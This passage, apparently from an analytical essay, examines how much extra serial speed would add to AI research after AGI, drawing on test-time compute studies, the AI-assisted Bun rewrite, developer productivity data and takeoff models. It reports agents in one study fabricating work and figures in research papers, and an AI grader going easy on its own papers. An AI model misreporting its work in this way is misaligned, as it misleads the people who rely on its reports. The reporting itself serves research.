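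But Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, found problems where one long chain of reasoning achieves as much as exponentially many short ones. Their examples involve checking whether a path connects two points in a network. Suppose the path has 20 forks with two branches each, and every wrong branch soon comes to a dead end. A chain long enough to backtrack finds the path in perhaps a hundred steps. A chain too short to backtrack has to guess right at all 20 forks, which happens about once in a million tries.

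*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that many important problems require steps that must be done in order, including simulating bodies that attract one another, making sequential decisions and answering mathematical questions. If so, no number of copies can replace serial speed on these problems. This is still a hypothesis, and it concerns only the hardest cases of each problem. Copies working in parallel may still solve most cases that arise in practice, or get close enough to the right answer to be useful.

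Chess falls in between. According to *Useful data*, Stockfish gained 179 Elo points when eight processor threads worked together on its search, and 218 when one thread had eight times as long.

Parallel attempts also need a way to pick the best one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, tested five cheap models on 100 programming problems each. The models solved 419 of the 500 when they answered once. When each model wrote three programs per problem and then judged which was best, the total fell to 376, partly because the judging step often returned no choice at all. Choosing from the same programs by which one passed the most public examples gave 453. The extra attempts had produced correct programs for more problems, but the models were bad at recognising them.

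In the same study, the effect of extra computation varied by task. On mathematics, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score rose from 77% to 87% with three attempts and a judging step, at about three and a half times the cost. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, scored 95% on its first answer and cost less than those attempts. On tasks that involved operating apps, Flash's score fell from 49% to 34% when it stopped to review its work every two steps. It couldn't undo its actions in the apps, so a bad action was much harder to recover from than a bad answer.

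### Projects that take hours or days

At 50 tokens per second, a model would use up the longest token budget in Zhou and colleagues' experiment in less than five and a half minutes. Arguments about speed superintelligence concern months and years of thought, and the few experiments on longer work have had mixed results.

The largest gain comes from *AutoDataBench* (2026), in which agents write data for improving another model. Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes per task and 0.541 with 180 minutes, mainly because it got better at making the material suitably difficult. Its weakest group of tasks improved from 0.06 to 0.44, and its best group at 45 minutes was no longer its best at 180. A test at a single time limit can therefore fail to distinguish what an AI does badly from what it hasn't had time to do. A Kimi K3 that ran four times faster would probably gain slightly less in 45 minutes,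 because it may spend some of that time waiting for other programs to run.

Agents also pace themselves. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) describes a machine-learning agent that ran under several time limits with almost identical instructions. At the same point in a run, its results differed depending on how much total time it expected to have. Its score six hours into a long run is therefore a poor predictor of its score under a six-hour limit. After a speedup, the agent would also have to learn that it can do more work in an hour.

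Even at their present speed, some agents don't seem to know how much they can do in the time they have. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), one agent tried six approaches to its problem, ruled them all out in the first 14 hours, and didn't change its approach again in the remaining 110. Another declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline. The researchers attribute this to agents learning from human data, which gives them a human sense of what fits into a few hours, although they could revise a paper hundreds of times in that period. At ten times the speed, the first agent would have run out of ideas within an hour and a half, with more than 120 hours left.

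Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, removed the deadline altogether. They gave nine agents 15 open research problems from scientists, mostly at US national laboratories, and let each agent work until it considered its paper complete, restarting it up to five times. The 135 papers took an average of about 14 hours each. None met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an honesty check, most often because they reported work the agent had never done or numbers that didn't match its own records.

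The standard was strict, since failing one condition made a paper unacceptable. The AI grader, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine contestants, although it passed only 11 of its own 15 papers on honesty. Even so, the agents didn't fail for lack of time, and running them ten times faster would have produced the same unacceptable papers in an hour and a half.

Hardly any of these experiments lasted longer than a few days, and most relied on automatic scoring, which works best for tasks with a clear right answer. No one yet knows how much an AI would gain from thinking about a single problem for a year. A performance curve that levels off after five minutes on a school contest provides little evidence about this, because most contest problems don't require such prolonged thought.

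### What a published score already includes

The score a developer announces for a model already reflects the thinking the model did to reach it. R1-32B used 12,000 tokens to score 55.8%, which takes four minutes at 50 tokens per second. Hardware 14 times as fast would produce the same score in 17 seconds. Braun makes this point about his chess program. He set its budgets as numbers of searches, so "faster hardware finishes sooner" and the play stays the same.

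This is a measurable form of the objection about earlier speed gains. If an AI reaches human level because its developers let it think for a long time, its human-level score already includes the benefit of that thinking. Anyone who claims that running the AI faster would also improve its answers has to show that the score would rise with still more thinking. The table shows how much a fourfold speedup would add by the same deadline, assuming that the AI spends all of the time thinking. The Elo figures are the sum of the gains from two doublings.

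| System | Thinking time, before and after | Change in result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, writing data | 45 to 180 minutes | 0.18 to 0.54 |
| R1-32B, contest mathematics | 2,000 to 8,000 tokens | 37.8% to 53.8% |
| R1-32B, contest mathematics | 4,000 to 16,000 tokens | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Komodo, chess | 10 to 40 seconds per game | 277 Elo points |
| Komodo, chess | 640 to 2,560 seconds per game | 110 Elo points |
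| Obscuro, Fog of War chess | 4 to 16 seconds per move | 33 Elo points |

The same speedup helps R1-32B about twice as much at 2,000 tokens as at 4,000, and helps Komodo two and a half times as much in fast games as in slow ones. So the benefit of speeding up an AGI depends on how long it was already thinking when it reached human level. Developers who want to be first have a strong incentive to let their model think for as long as it helps, as OpenAI did when it spent about $3,000 per puzzle on o3. An AGI that first reaches human level this way may already be at the point where more thinking barely improves its results. Making it much faster would then produce the same human-level work sooner. If it instead reaches human level after a few seconds of thought, with its scores still climbing, extra speed would soon improve the quality of its work as well.

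## Observations of fast AI systems in real work

AI systems already finish some large jobs much sooner than people could, so the effects of their speed are visible before anyone has built an AGI. A programming project from May 2026 is one well-documented case.

Developers use Bun to run and test JavaScript programs, and it has over 22 million downloads a month. Its code was in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves, and mistakes in this caused crashes and memory leaks. Rust catches many of these mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translated all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days. Sumner, who created Bun, estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

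Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. He then ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. Sumner monitored the results and, when a mistake recurred, changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

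The copies finished in 11 days what would have taken three engineers a year. That is about 33 times faster, but little of the speedup came from serial speed. The copies produced 690 million tokens. At 50 tokens per second, a typical pace for a large model, one copy running nonstop would have needed about 160 days to generate them. That is about 2.3 times faster than the engineers, whose year includes nights off. Running copies side by side provided the remaining factor of 14.5. Sumner doesn't give the model's actual speed, and the estimate leaves out the time copies spent reading code and waiting for tests, so a single copy might have needed much longer.

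According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing the Rust code took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. At the peak, copies of the AI wrote 1,300 lines per minute, none of which worked yet. Most of the remaining time went into making the program start and pass its tests on six platforms. Copies undid each other's changes, and a single slow search could freeze the machine's disk for minutes, a problem that faster thinking would not have fixed.

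The translated program needed more work before general release. Sumner reports 11 rounds of security review and 19 known new faults, all since fixed. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code switched to the new Bun 34 days after Sumner merged it into the main code. Willison (2026) found the new version in his copy of Claude Code on 19 July, when Bun's latest numbered release still predated the rewrite. That was 77 days after the project began and 66 days after the merge. If a rewrite by hand had needed the same 66 days after merging, it would have taken 431 days in total. The AI project was therefore about 5.6 times faster up to 19 July, compared with 33 times faster up to the merge.

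The job suited AI unusually well because the old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and more than a million automatic checks could verify whether it did. The one-year estimate is also a self-report from an Anthropic employee who used an unreleased Anthropic model. Sumner says that without AI his team would have kept fixing bugs one at a time, so nobody would have spent that year on the project. The real gain was therefore a program that otherwise wouldn't exist, not three years of saved labour.

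### A 52-fold speedup of the code

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

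The 52 is the running time of the original code divided by that of the improved code, so a training run that took 52 minutes would now take one. Anthropic doesn't say how long Claude worked on it, and the 52 would be the same whether it took ten minutes or ten hours. Calculating a pace ratio would require knowing how long the model and the researcher each took to reach the same speedup, such as 4 times.

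Claude's 52-fold speedup was 13 times the researcher's 4-fold speedup, but that ratio doesn't measure how much better Claude was at the task. A 4-fold speedup takes two doublings of the code's speed, and a 52-fold speedup takes about 5.7. If the researcher could keep doubling the speed at the same rate, reaching 52-fold would take 11 to 23 hours. The later doublings are probably harder, and the researcher might not manage some of them at all, but a few hours of human work isn't enough to find out. Anthropic also warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was and doesn't carry over to real training runs.

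In another of its examples, Claude-powered agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work. Two people work about 80 hours a week, so the agents used about ten times as much working time, and the comparison doesn't show that they worked faster. People chose the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

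A repair job comes closer to measuring pace. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little background. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the cause in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally take two or three days, which makes Claude 8 to 12 times as fast, assuming eight-hour days, on a task where most of the steps had to be done in order. This estimate comes from a single success that Anthropic chose to publish.

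### From lines of code to finished software

Anthropic reports that, across the company, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because people often overestimate how much AI helps them. All these figures are self-reported by a company that sells the AI in question, though it is frank about their weaknesses.

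*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at another company, which makes business software. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. The company paid for AI tools without limits. It supplied the data for the study but took no part in the analysis.

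Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that adopting AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using the tools, and by more as they used them more. Two stricter methods gave increases of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, but these methods tend to understate effects that grow with use. Spending on Claude Code per developer rose twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7.

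The extra pull requests were larger than before and more often added features or fixed bugs, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. But the records don't show how much the new code was worth. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. The researchers regard their results as an upper bound for the industry. Findings from earlier studies they cite range from a 19% slowdown among experienced open-source programmers to speedups of 21–56% on isolated tasks.

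*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the work through to software that people can download. It uses records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and usage data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

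| What a developer produces | Output with AI, compared with without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers chose when to adopt AI, and some may have adopted it because they were about to start a busy project. That could inflate every figure in the table, but it doesn't easily explain why the effect shrinks at each stage. Among these developers, agents that work alongside a programmer raised lines of code 8.4-fold, close to Anthropic's eightfold figure, but raised releases by only 20%. Anthropic's engineers may well turn more of their code into useful results than the average GitHub user does, but a count of lines doesn't measure that.

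### What used up the speed

Human review took up much of the time that AI saved. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Even so, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than comparable ones by the same author.

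Other projects save time by not reviewing at all. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. They also closed faster than other pull requests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports that roughly 80% of other pull requests were reviewed, and that the rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so it probably comes from people who submit very many AI changes. Reviewers also left fewer comments per line on all kinds of code, including code without traceable AI use.

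These figures don't measure how much quality the projects lost. At He and colleagues' company, the share of changes that someone later reversed stayed about the same, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. That share would not reflect problems with code that works today but will be hard to modify in two years.

Experiments also limit how much a faster AI speeds up work, especially in AI research. Claude can write a new version of the training code quickly, but it must run and time each version to learn whether the change helped. Making the code faster shortens that wait, but most research ideas don't speed up their own experiments, and those experiments still need available computers.

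AI also lacks some of the skills it needs to get results from its speed, particularly judgment about what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone off course and asked Claude models to propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So a researcher who chooses well can still save an AI many hours of fast work in the wrong direction.

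Demand can run out too. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The share of new apps that failed to find even a modest audience grew. Either the additional apps were poor or people need longer to discover them, and the data can't distinguish these explanations. A faster programmer could improve the apps, but users would have no more time to use them.

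### Speed that today's output already includes

These cases support the objection that early speed gains are already counted. AI became very fast at writing code while it still needed people to choose goals and check results. Software and AI models released in 2026 already include the benefit of that speed. By May 2026, Anthropic credited Claude with more than 80% of the code it merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A forecaster who multiplied the 2026 rate of improvement in Anthropic's models by eight to account for an AGI's faster coding would therefore count Claude's speed twice.

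Speeding up the same steps further may also add little. If Claude had translated Bun ten times faster, the first 11 days would have shrunk to about one. The 77 days up to Willison's check would have become about 67, making the project about 15% faster.

Demirer and colleagues reach a similar result with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, so more code is of limited use without more people to check and assemble it. For example, if 1% more code currently yields 0.5% more finished output at a single stage, their model implies that even unlimited code would raise finished output by only 26% if human effort stayed the same.

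These observations show that people already get part of the benefit of fast coding, and that the rest depends on the slower stages. They don't prove that an AGI would gain little from more speed.

### When the last human step disappears

The same evidence can be read the opposite way, with most of the gains from today's AI speed delayed until AI can also do the reviewing, much as one missing skill can hold back all of an AI's others. Demirer and colleagues' model allows for this, because its 26% limit applies only while some stage needs people. Once every stage is fully automated, human effort no longer limits output.

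The company studied by He and colleagues has already partly automated its code review. The share of pull requests that received an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and near the end of the study the company began to approve some changes automatically. If it had required a careful human reading of every change, it would probably have merged far fewer. Anthropic estimates that an automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The engineers who wrote that code had missed these bugs, so Claude can evidently find faults that people overlook. The estimate does not cover the faults that people normally find, which Claude would also have to catch before anyone could safely leave the reviewing to it.

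An AGI could, by definition, review code and choose projects at least as well as people, so the opposite reading is right that its arrival could put to use a good deal of speed that AI had years earlier. How quickly this happened would depend on both the AI and the organisations using it. At the company in He and colleagues' study, developers came close to doubling their output only after about nine months with AI tools, as they used the tools more and the company rebuilt its review process. An AGI might require less adjustment, since it could learn the company's work without waiting for people to learn how to direct it.

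Removing people also wouldn't remove every delay. Some faults in the new Bun appeared only in particular projects or under unusual conditions. An AGI could simulate many of these situations but might still need real users to find the remaining faults. A business that sells apps would still have to find customers. An AI laboratory depends less on customers because it can use better research software itself, but its experiments need computers. Anthropic expects that if AI did all of its own development, the speed of progress would depend on how much computing power was available and on the discovery of more efficient methods. Its staff already have far more ideas and initiatives than it has the capacity to pursue. Producing ideas faster would only add to this backlog, unless the AI could also predict which experiments would fail so that the laboratory could skip them.

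## Forecasting models of what extra speed adds after the first AGI

When only part of a job gets faster, the rest of it limits the gain. Computer engineers express this with a formula known as Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work runs k times faster and the remainder takes as long as before, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose a laboratory spends 80% of its research time thinking and writing code, and 20% waiting for experiments. An AI that did the thinking and coding ten times faster would make the research as a whole 3.6 times faster. If it did them a hundred times faster, the research would go 4.8 times faster, so the second tenfold speedup would add only about a third. However fast the AI was, the research could not go more than 5 times faster, because the experiments would still take as long.

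| Share of the work that speeds up | Overall, at k = 10 | Overall, at k = 100 | Gain from the second tenfold speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 1.1 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times | 10 times |

When everything speeds up, the second tenfold gain in speed multiplies productivity by as much as the first. An AGI that already worked ten times faster than people, because of speed gained before it existed, could then become ten times more productive again. With k still at 10, raising s from 80% to 100% would increase the pace of research from 3.6 times the original to 10 times.

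But automating every human task would not by itself bring s to 100%, because experiments and training runs would still take time. The formula also assumes a fixed amount of waiting, whereas an AI with plenty of time to think might need fewer experiments. Cutting the wait from 20% of the original time to 10% would raise the maximum speedup from 5 times to 10 times. Forecasting models produce different results largely because they use different assumptions about how much of AI research can speed up and how far thinking can replace experiments.

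### From partial automation to AGI

Davidson described his takeoff model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The model measures progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the quality of the algorithms that use it:

effective compute in the largest training run = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

If a new algorithm reaches the same result with half the computation, software quality has doubled.

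Davidson first estimates how much more effective compute it takes to train an AGI than to train an AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, though he finds anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. He based this on weak clues from biology and existing AI systems.

The model then calculates how long people would need to cross that gap without help from AI, by spending more on training, designing better chips and finding better algorithms. At his best-guess settings, this takes about 12 years.

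The model then includes AI doing some of the work. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks in software research, chip research and the wider economy. Research speeds up and budgets grow, which raises effective compute further. This feedback cuts the 12 years to about 5. Davidson also ran the model many times with inputs drawn from the ranges he thought plausible. The median run took 2.9 years, with a tenth of runs taking less than 0.8 years and a tenth more than 12.5.

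Partial automation helps only modestly at first. Davidson guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up about 1.3 times, and automating 40% about 1.8 times. Amdahl's law gives similar figures, 1.25 and 1.7, even if the AI does its share instantly.

His model therefore includes the speedup from AI before AGI, as the objection about earlier gains requires. Even so, his best guess is that less than a year would pass between AGI and superintelligence, unless humanity chose to go slower. By superintelligence he means AI that very significantly surpasses people at essentially all cognitive tasks. His two main reasons are that AGI would multiply the effort going into software research by more than ten, and that software quality was already doubling about once a year.

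If ten times the effort brought ten times the progress, software would improve about a thousandfold in a year (ten doublings). That is three of the four orders of magnitude that, in his best guess, separate the 20% system from AGI. These gains all come after AGI, so they aren't counted twice.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that ten times as many researchers make ten times as much progress. If they made only about three times as much, because they got in each other's way, software would improve about ninefold in the year instead of a thousandfold. The calculation also assumes that each doubling is no harder than the last.

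Other assumptions may make the transition look smoother than it would be. The model assumes that abilities improve continuously as effective compute grows and that a shortage of data never slows progress. It also leaves out the delay between developing an AI and deploying it. Davidson says the period after AGI was not his main focus, so his estimate of less than a year deserves less weight than his work on the years before AGI.

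### When AIs improve their own software

Forethought studied that later period more closely, asking whether progress would keep accelerating once AI did all AI research, even if no chips were added. The feedback is like the speed explosion, except that the extra research effort comes from better software instead of faster chips. Here too, each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

The balance between these effects depends on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much work as the one before, and a research force twice as large completes it in the same time. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

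Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next three take 41, 55 and 74 days. Software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year. If r is 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and the whole infinite series of doublings would end in less than three months. Forethought expects r to fall as software approaches physical limits, which would stop the acceleration, but nobody knows how far above the first AGI those limits are.

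The evidence on r comes from periods when people did the research. For image recognition, an analysis by Epoch AI put r at about 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess, the central estimate was 0.8. Forethought raised its estimate to between 1 and 4, mainly to allow for new abilities that measures of efficiency leave out. It then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had growing computing power for their experiments and the AIs in this scenario would not. That range includes values that imply acceleration and values that imply slowdown, so these data can't show which would happen.

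The size of the initial research force is also uncertain. Forethought warns that the first AI able to automate research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do only as much as a few thousand experts. An AGI like this would have a very low pace ratio at first.

### Many researchers or faster ones

Forethought's growth curves leave out the cost of working in parallel. When a laboratory doubles its staff, some of the new people repeat work others are doing or wait for results they need. Economists call this "stepping on toes". A researcher who works twice as fast doesn't have this problem, so serial speed has an advantage over extra copies in a model that includes this penalty.

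The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes such a penalty. By default, it assumes that the useful coding work of a large team grows roughly with the square root of the team's size, so a hundred times as many coders do only about ten times as much useful work. If the penalty didn't apply to speed gains at all, making coders ten times faster would add about as much useful work as running a hundred times as many copies.

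The model then combines this coding work with the computing power available for experiments. If computing power stays the same and the two inputs start with equal weight, the number of experiments grows by a factor of

(0.5 + 0.5 × L^(−0.155))^(−1/0.155)

where L is the increase in useful coding work. The equal weights are an assumption for this example, while the exponent is the model's median estimate.

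| Change in the coders | Increase in useful coding work | Increase in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many copies | 3.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 times the speed | 10 times | 2.9 times |
| 100 times as many copies | 10 times | 2.9 times |
| 100 times the speed | 100 times | 6.7 times |
| Unlimited speed | Unlimited | 87 times |

Amdahl's law is the same formula with −1 in place of −0.155. With equal weights, it would limit the gain to 2 times, rather than the 87 times in the AI Futures model. The limit is higher in that model because coding work can partly make up for a lack of computing power, for example when better code gets more experiments out of the same chips. A modest change in one exponent therefore determines whether faster thinking alone adds very little to research or can speed it up many times.

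The available evidence doesn't determine this exponent. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an earlier attempt to measure how well research labour and computing power can replace each other was inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of each, though this would be expensive. Failing that, they suggest that laboratories at least ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers or twice the computers.

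Faster coding also doesn't improve the choice of experiments. The AI Futures model treats skill at choosing them, called research taste, as a separate input. It assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times as much research taste as the median researcher. A sped-up copy of a median researcher would run more experiments but choose them no better, unless it learned from the results.

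The AI Futures Project now expects full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did. A significant part of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before that point. This matters for the objection because a forecaster who expects little speedup before full automation leaves more of it to come afterwards.

A much simpler model still predicts large gains. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. In its median run, AI does more than 99% of AI research by late 2032, and in most runs research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. It produces these results without the complete automation of coding and the superhuman research taste that drive the fastest AI Futures scenarios.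 But it assumes that computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates, so it is of little use for predicting what would happen if either slowed.

An Epoch AI analysis of parallel research considers what happens if the penalty gets worse as the workforce grows. A mild limit would slow an explosion in research, while a hard limit would prevent it even after full automation. A laboratory might get around the limit by making research easier to split up. It could also improve each copy of the AI instead of adding more copies, since an AI may develop better research taste much faster than a person can.

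### Waiting for experiments and training

Most of the computing power in an AI laboratory already goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If a laboratory had millions of fast AI researchers but the same chips, it would soon have a very long queue of experiments waiting to run.

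Forethought suggests several ways to reduce the time spent on experiments. More efficient algorithms let each experiment use less computation. AIs with time to spare could find mistakes in an experiment before it starts and end it as soon as the answer is clear. They could also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation.

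Small experiments may be a poor guide to which algorithms work best for large models. In one set of estimates that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, algorithmic progress made small models about 1.5 times more efficient each year and the largest ones about 2.5 times. Some improvements evidently help only at large scale. In an extreme case, a laboratory that stopped adding chips would eventually gain nothing from better algorithms, because it couldn't train a model large enough to benefit from them.

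Training runs cause a different delay. If each generation of AI takes two months to train, a laboratory can produce only six generations in a year, however fast its researchers think. Forethought answers that the laboratory can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms become 30 times more efficient, the laboratory can train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time, or about 20 days.

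The laboratory gives up part of the improvement in each model to get the next one sooner. If it can keep doing this, training time need not set a fixed limit on progress. Training time would still delay the first few generations, which determine what happens in the months after AGI.

### One jump or lasting growth

In a simple model of research, faster minds could produce the single jump in output that Tomasik attributes to Hanson. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. On those figures, doubling research effort eventually makes software twice as good.

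If AI researchers then get a one-time tenfold boost in productivity and nothing else changes, software progress speeds up for a while, then returns to its old rate because the easier discoveries run out sooner. Software ends up ten times better than it would otherwise have been. Since it was tripling each year, that puts the laboratory about two years ahead. If only 80% of the research runs ten times faster, the overall speedup is 3.6 times and the lead is about 14 months.

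A single speedup brings a jump, but the acceleration lasts only if the better software produces further speedups. In the months after the first AGI, a two-year lead over rivals could still matter enormously to a company or government.

Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) described two modes for an economy. When demand for investment is low, better technology mainly leads people to save more. When demand is high enough, better technology can raise the growth rate itself, in principle to a very high level.

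He also modelled an economy in which people could create skilled workers by running copies of emulated human brains on computers, and concluded that it should double in size within months. That growth comes from investing in more workers, which raises throughput but not serial speed.

### Thorstad on growth and bottlenecks

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that machine intelligence can grow as quickly as the argument for a technological singularity assumes. According to a summary of his *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, even a small fall in research productivity has a large effect when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

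Chips are his main historical example. From 1971 to 2014 their capacity doubled about every two years, but by one estimate the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold. The industry made up for this by putting in vastly more money and labour.

The example weakens the case for an explosion less than it first appears to. Over those 43 years, capacity doubled about 21 times, while the research effort needed to keep up that pace doubled only about 4 times. In Forethought's terms, r was about 5. Forethought's own estimates are about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for AI chips, though it says they may be too high. If every improvement in chips had made the researchers proportionally more productive, progress would have accelerated, because the diminishing returns weren't steep enough to prevent it.

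Thorstad's point that no process can run faster than its slowest component is harder to answer. Some search algorithms may have little room for improvement, and supply chains can't quickly produce a thousand times as much. An explosion in software alone would not have to wait for chip factories, which is why the argument over experiments and fixed computing power matters.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar bottleneck within software. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI research improves only one of them. Total efficiency can then at most double, however good that process becomes, as in Amdahl's law. Progress would come in a spurt and then stall until AI could improve the other process too. Some processes also have natural limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can never run more than twice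 as fast on it.

AI could likewise become much better at finding algorithms without becoming much better at everything else. It might improve very fast at tasks with answers that a computer can check quickly, such as mathematics and much of programming, and more slowly at messier work. Such an AI could transform research on algorithms and still not meet Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence.

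### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to calculate whether AI research had already begun to accelerate by itself. They asked whether better AI would be enough to speed up progress if the number of people and the amount of computing power stayed the same. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per point of ability × points of ability from better algorithms > 1

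They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The return to research is about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year. The third quantity is about 6.5, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The condition then holds if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

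At that threshold, the 4.5 points from one doubling would make research twice as productive. The next doubling needs twice as much work, so it would take as long as the last. Forethought describes this same balance with r equal to 1.

To estimate the actual figure, they compared two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity then, but by 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. That is a compounded gain of about 9% per point, too little for acceleration to sustain itself.

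Both numbers in this comparison could easily be wrong. The fourfold gain is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues list some estimates of algorithmic progress at ten times per year instead of three. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would be enough.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the current figure may be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is most useful for identifying which measurements would settle the question.

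The model measures AI labour by combining how capable the AI is with how much computing power runs it, so one copy at ten times the speed counts the same as ten ordinary copies. This undervalues a faster AGI if serial speed avoids the penalty for parallel work, and overvalues a large number of slow copies if extra copies soon interfere with each other's work.

### When the test takes longer than the thought

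*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models research as a search for ideas that work. At each step, an AI chooses a hypothesis and tests it. A more intelligent AI chooses better hypotheses, but every test takes the same amount of time.

An AI's intelligence is the chance, b, that it picks the best available hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random. If a share p of the hypotheses would help, the chance that its next test is useful is

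b + (1 − b) × p

Luuk compared an ordinary researcher, with b = 0.1, to a superintelligent one, with b = 0.9. If one hypothesis in ten is useful, their chances of success are 19% and 91%, so the superintelligent researcher advances about 4.8 times as fast. If only one in a hundred is useful, it advances about 8.3 times as fast. It can never advance more than 9 times as fast, which is the ratio between the two values of b.

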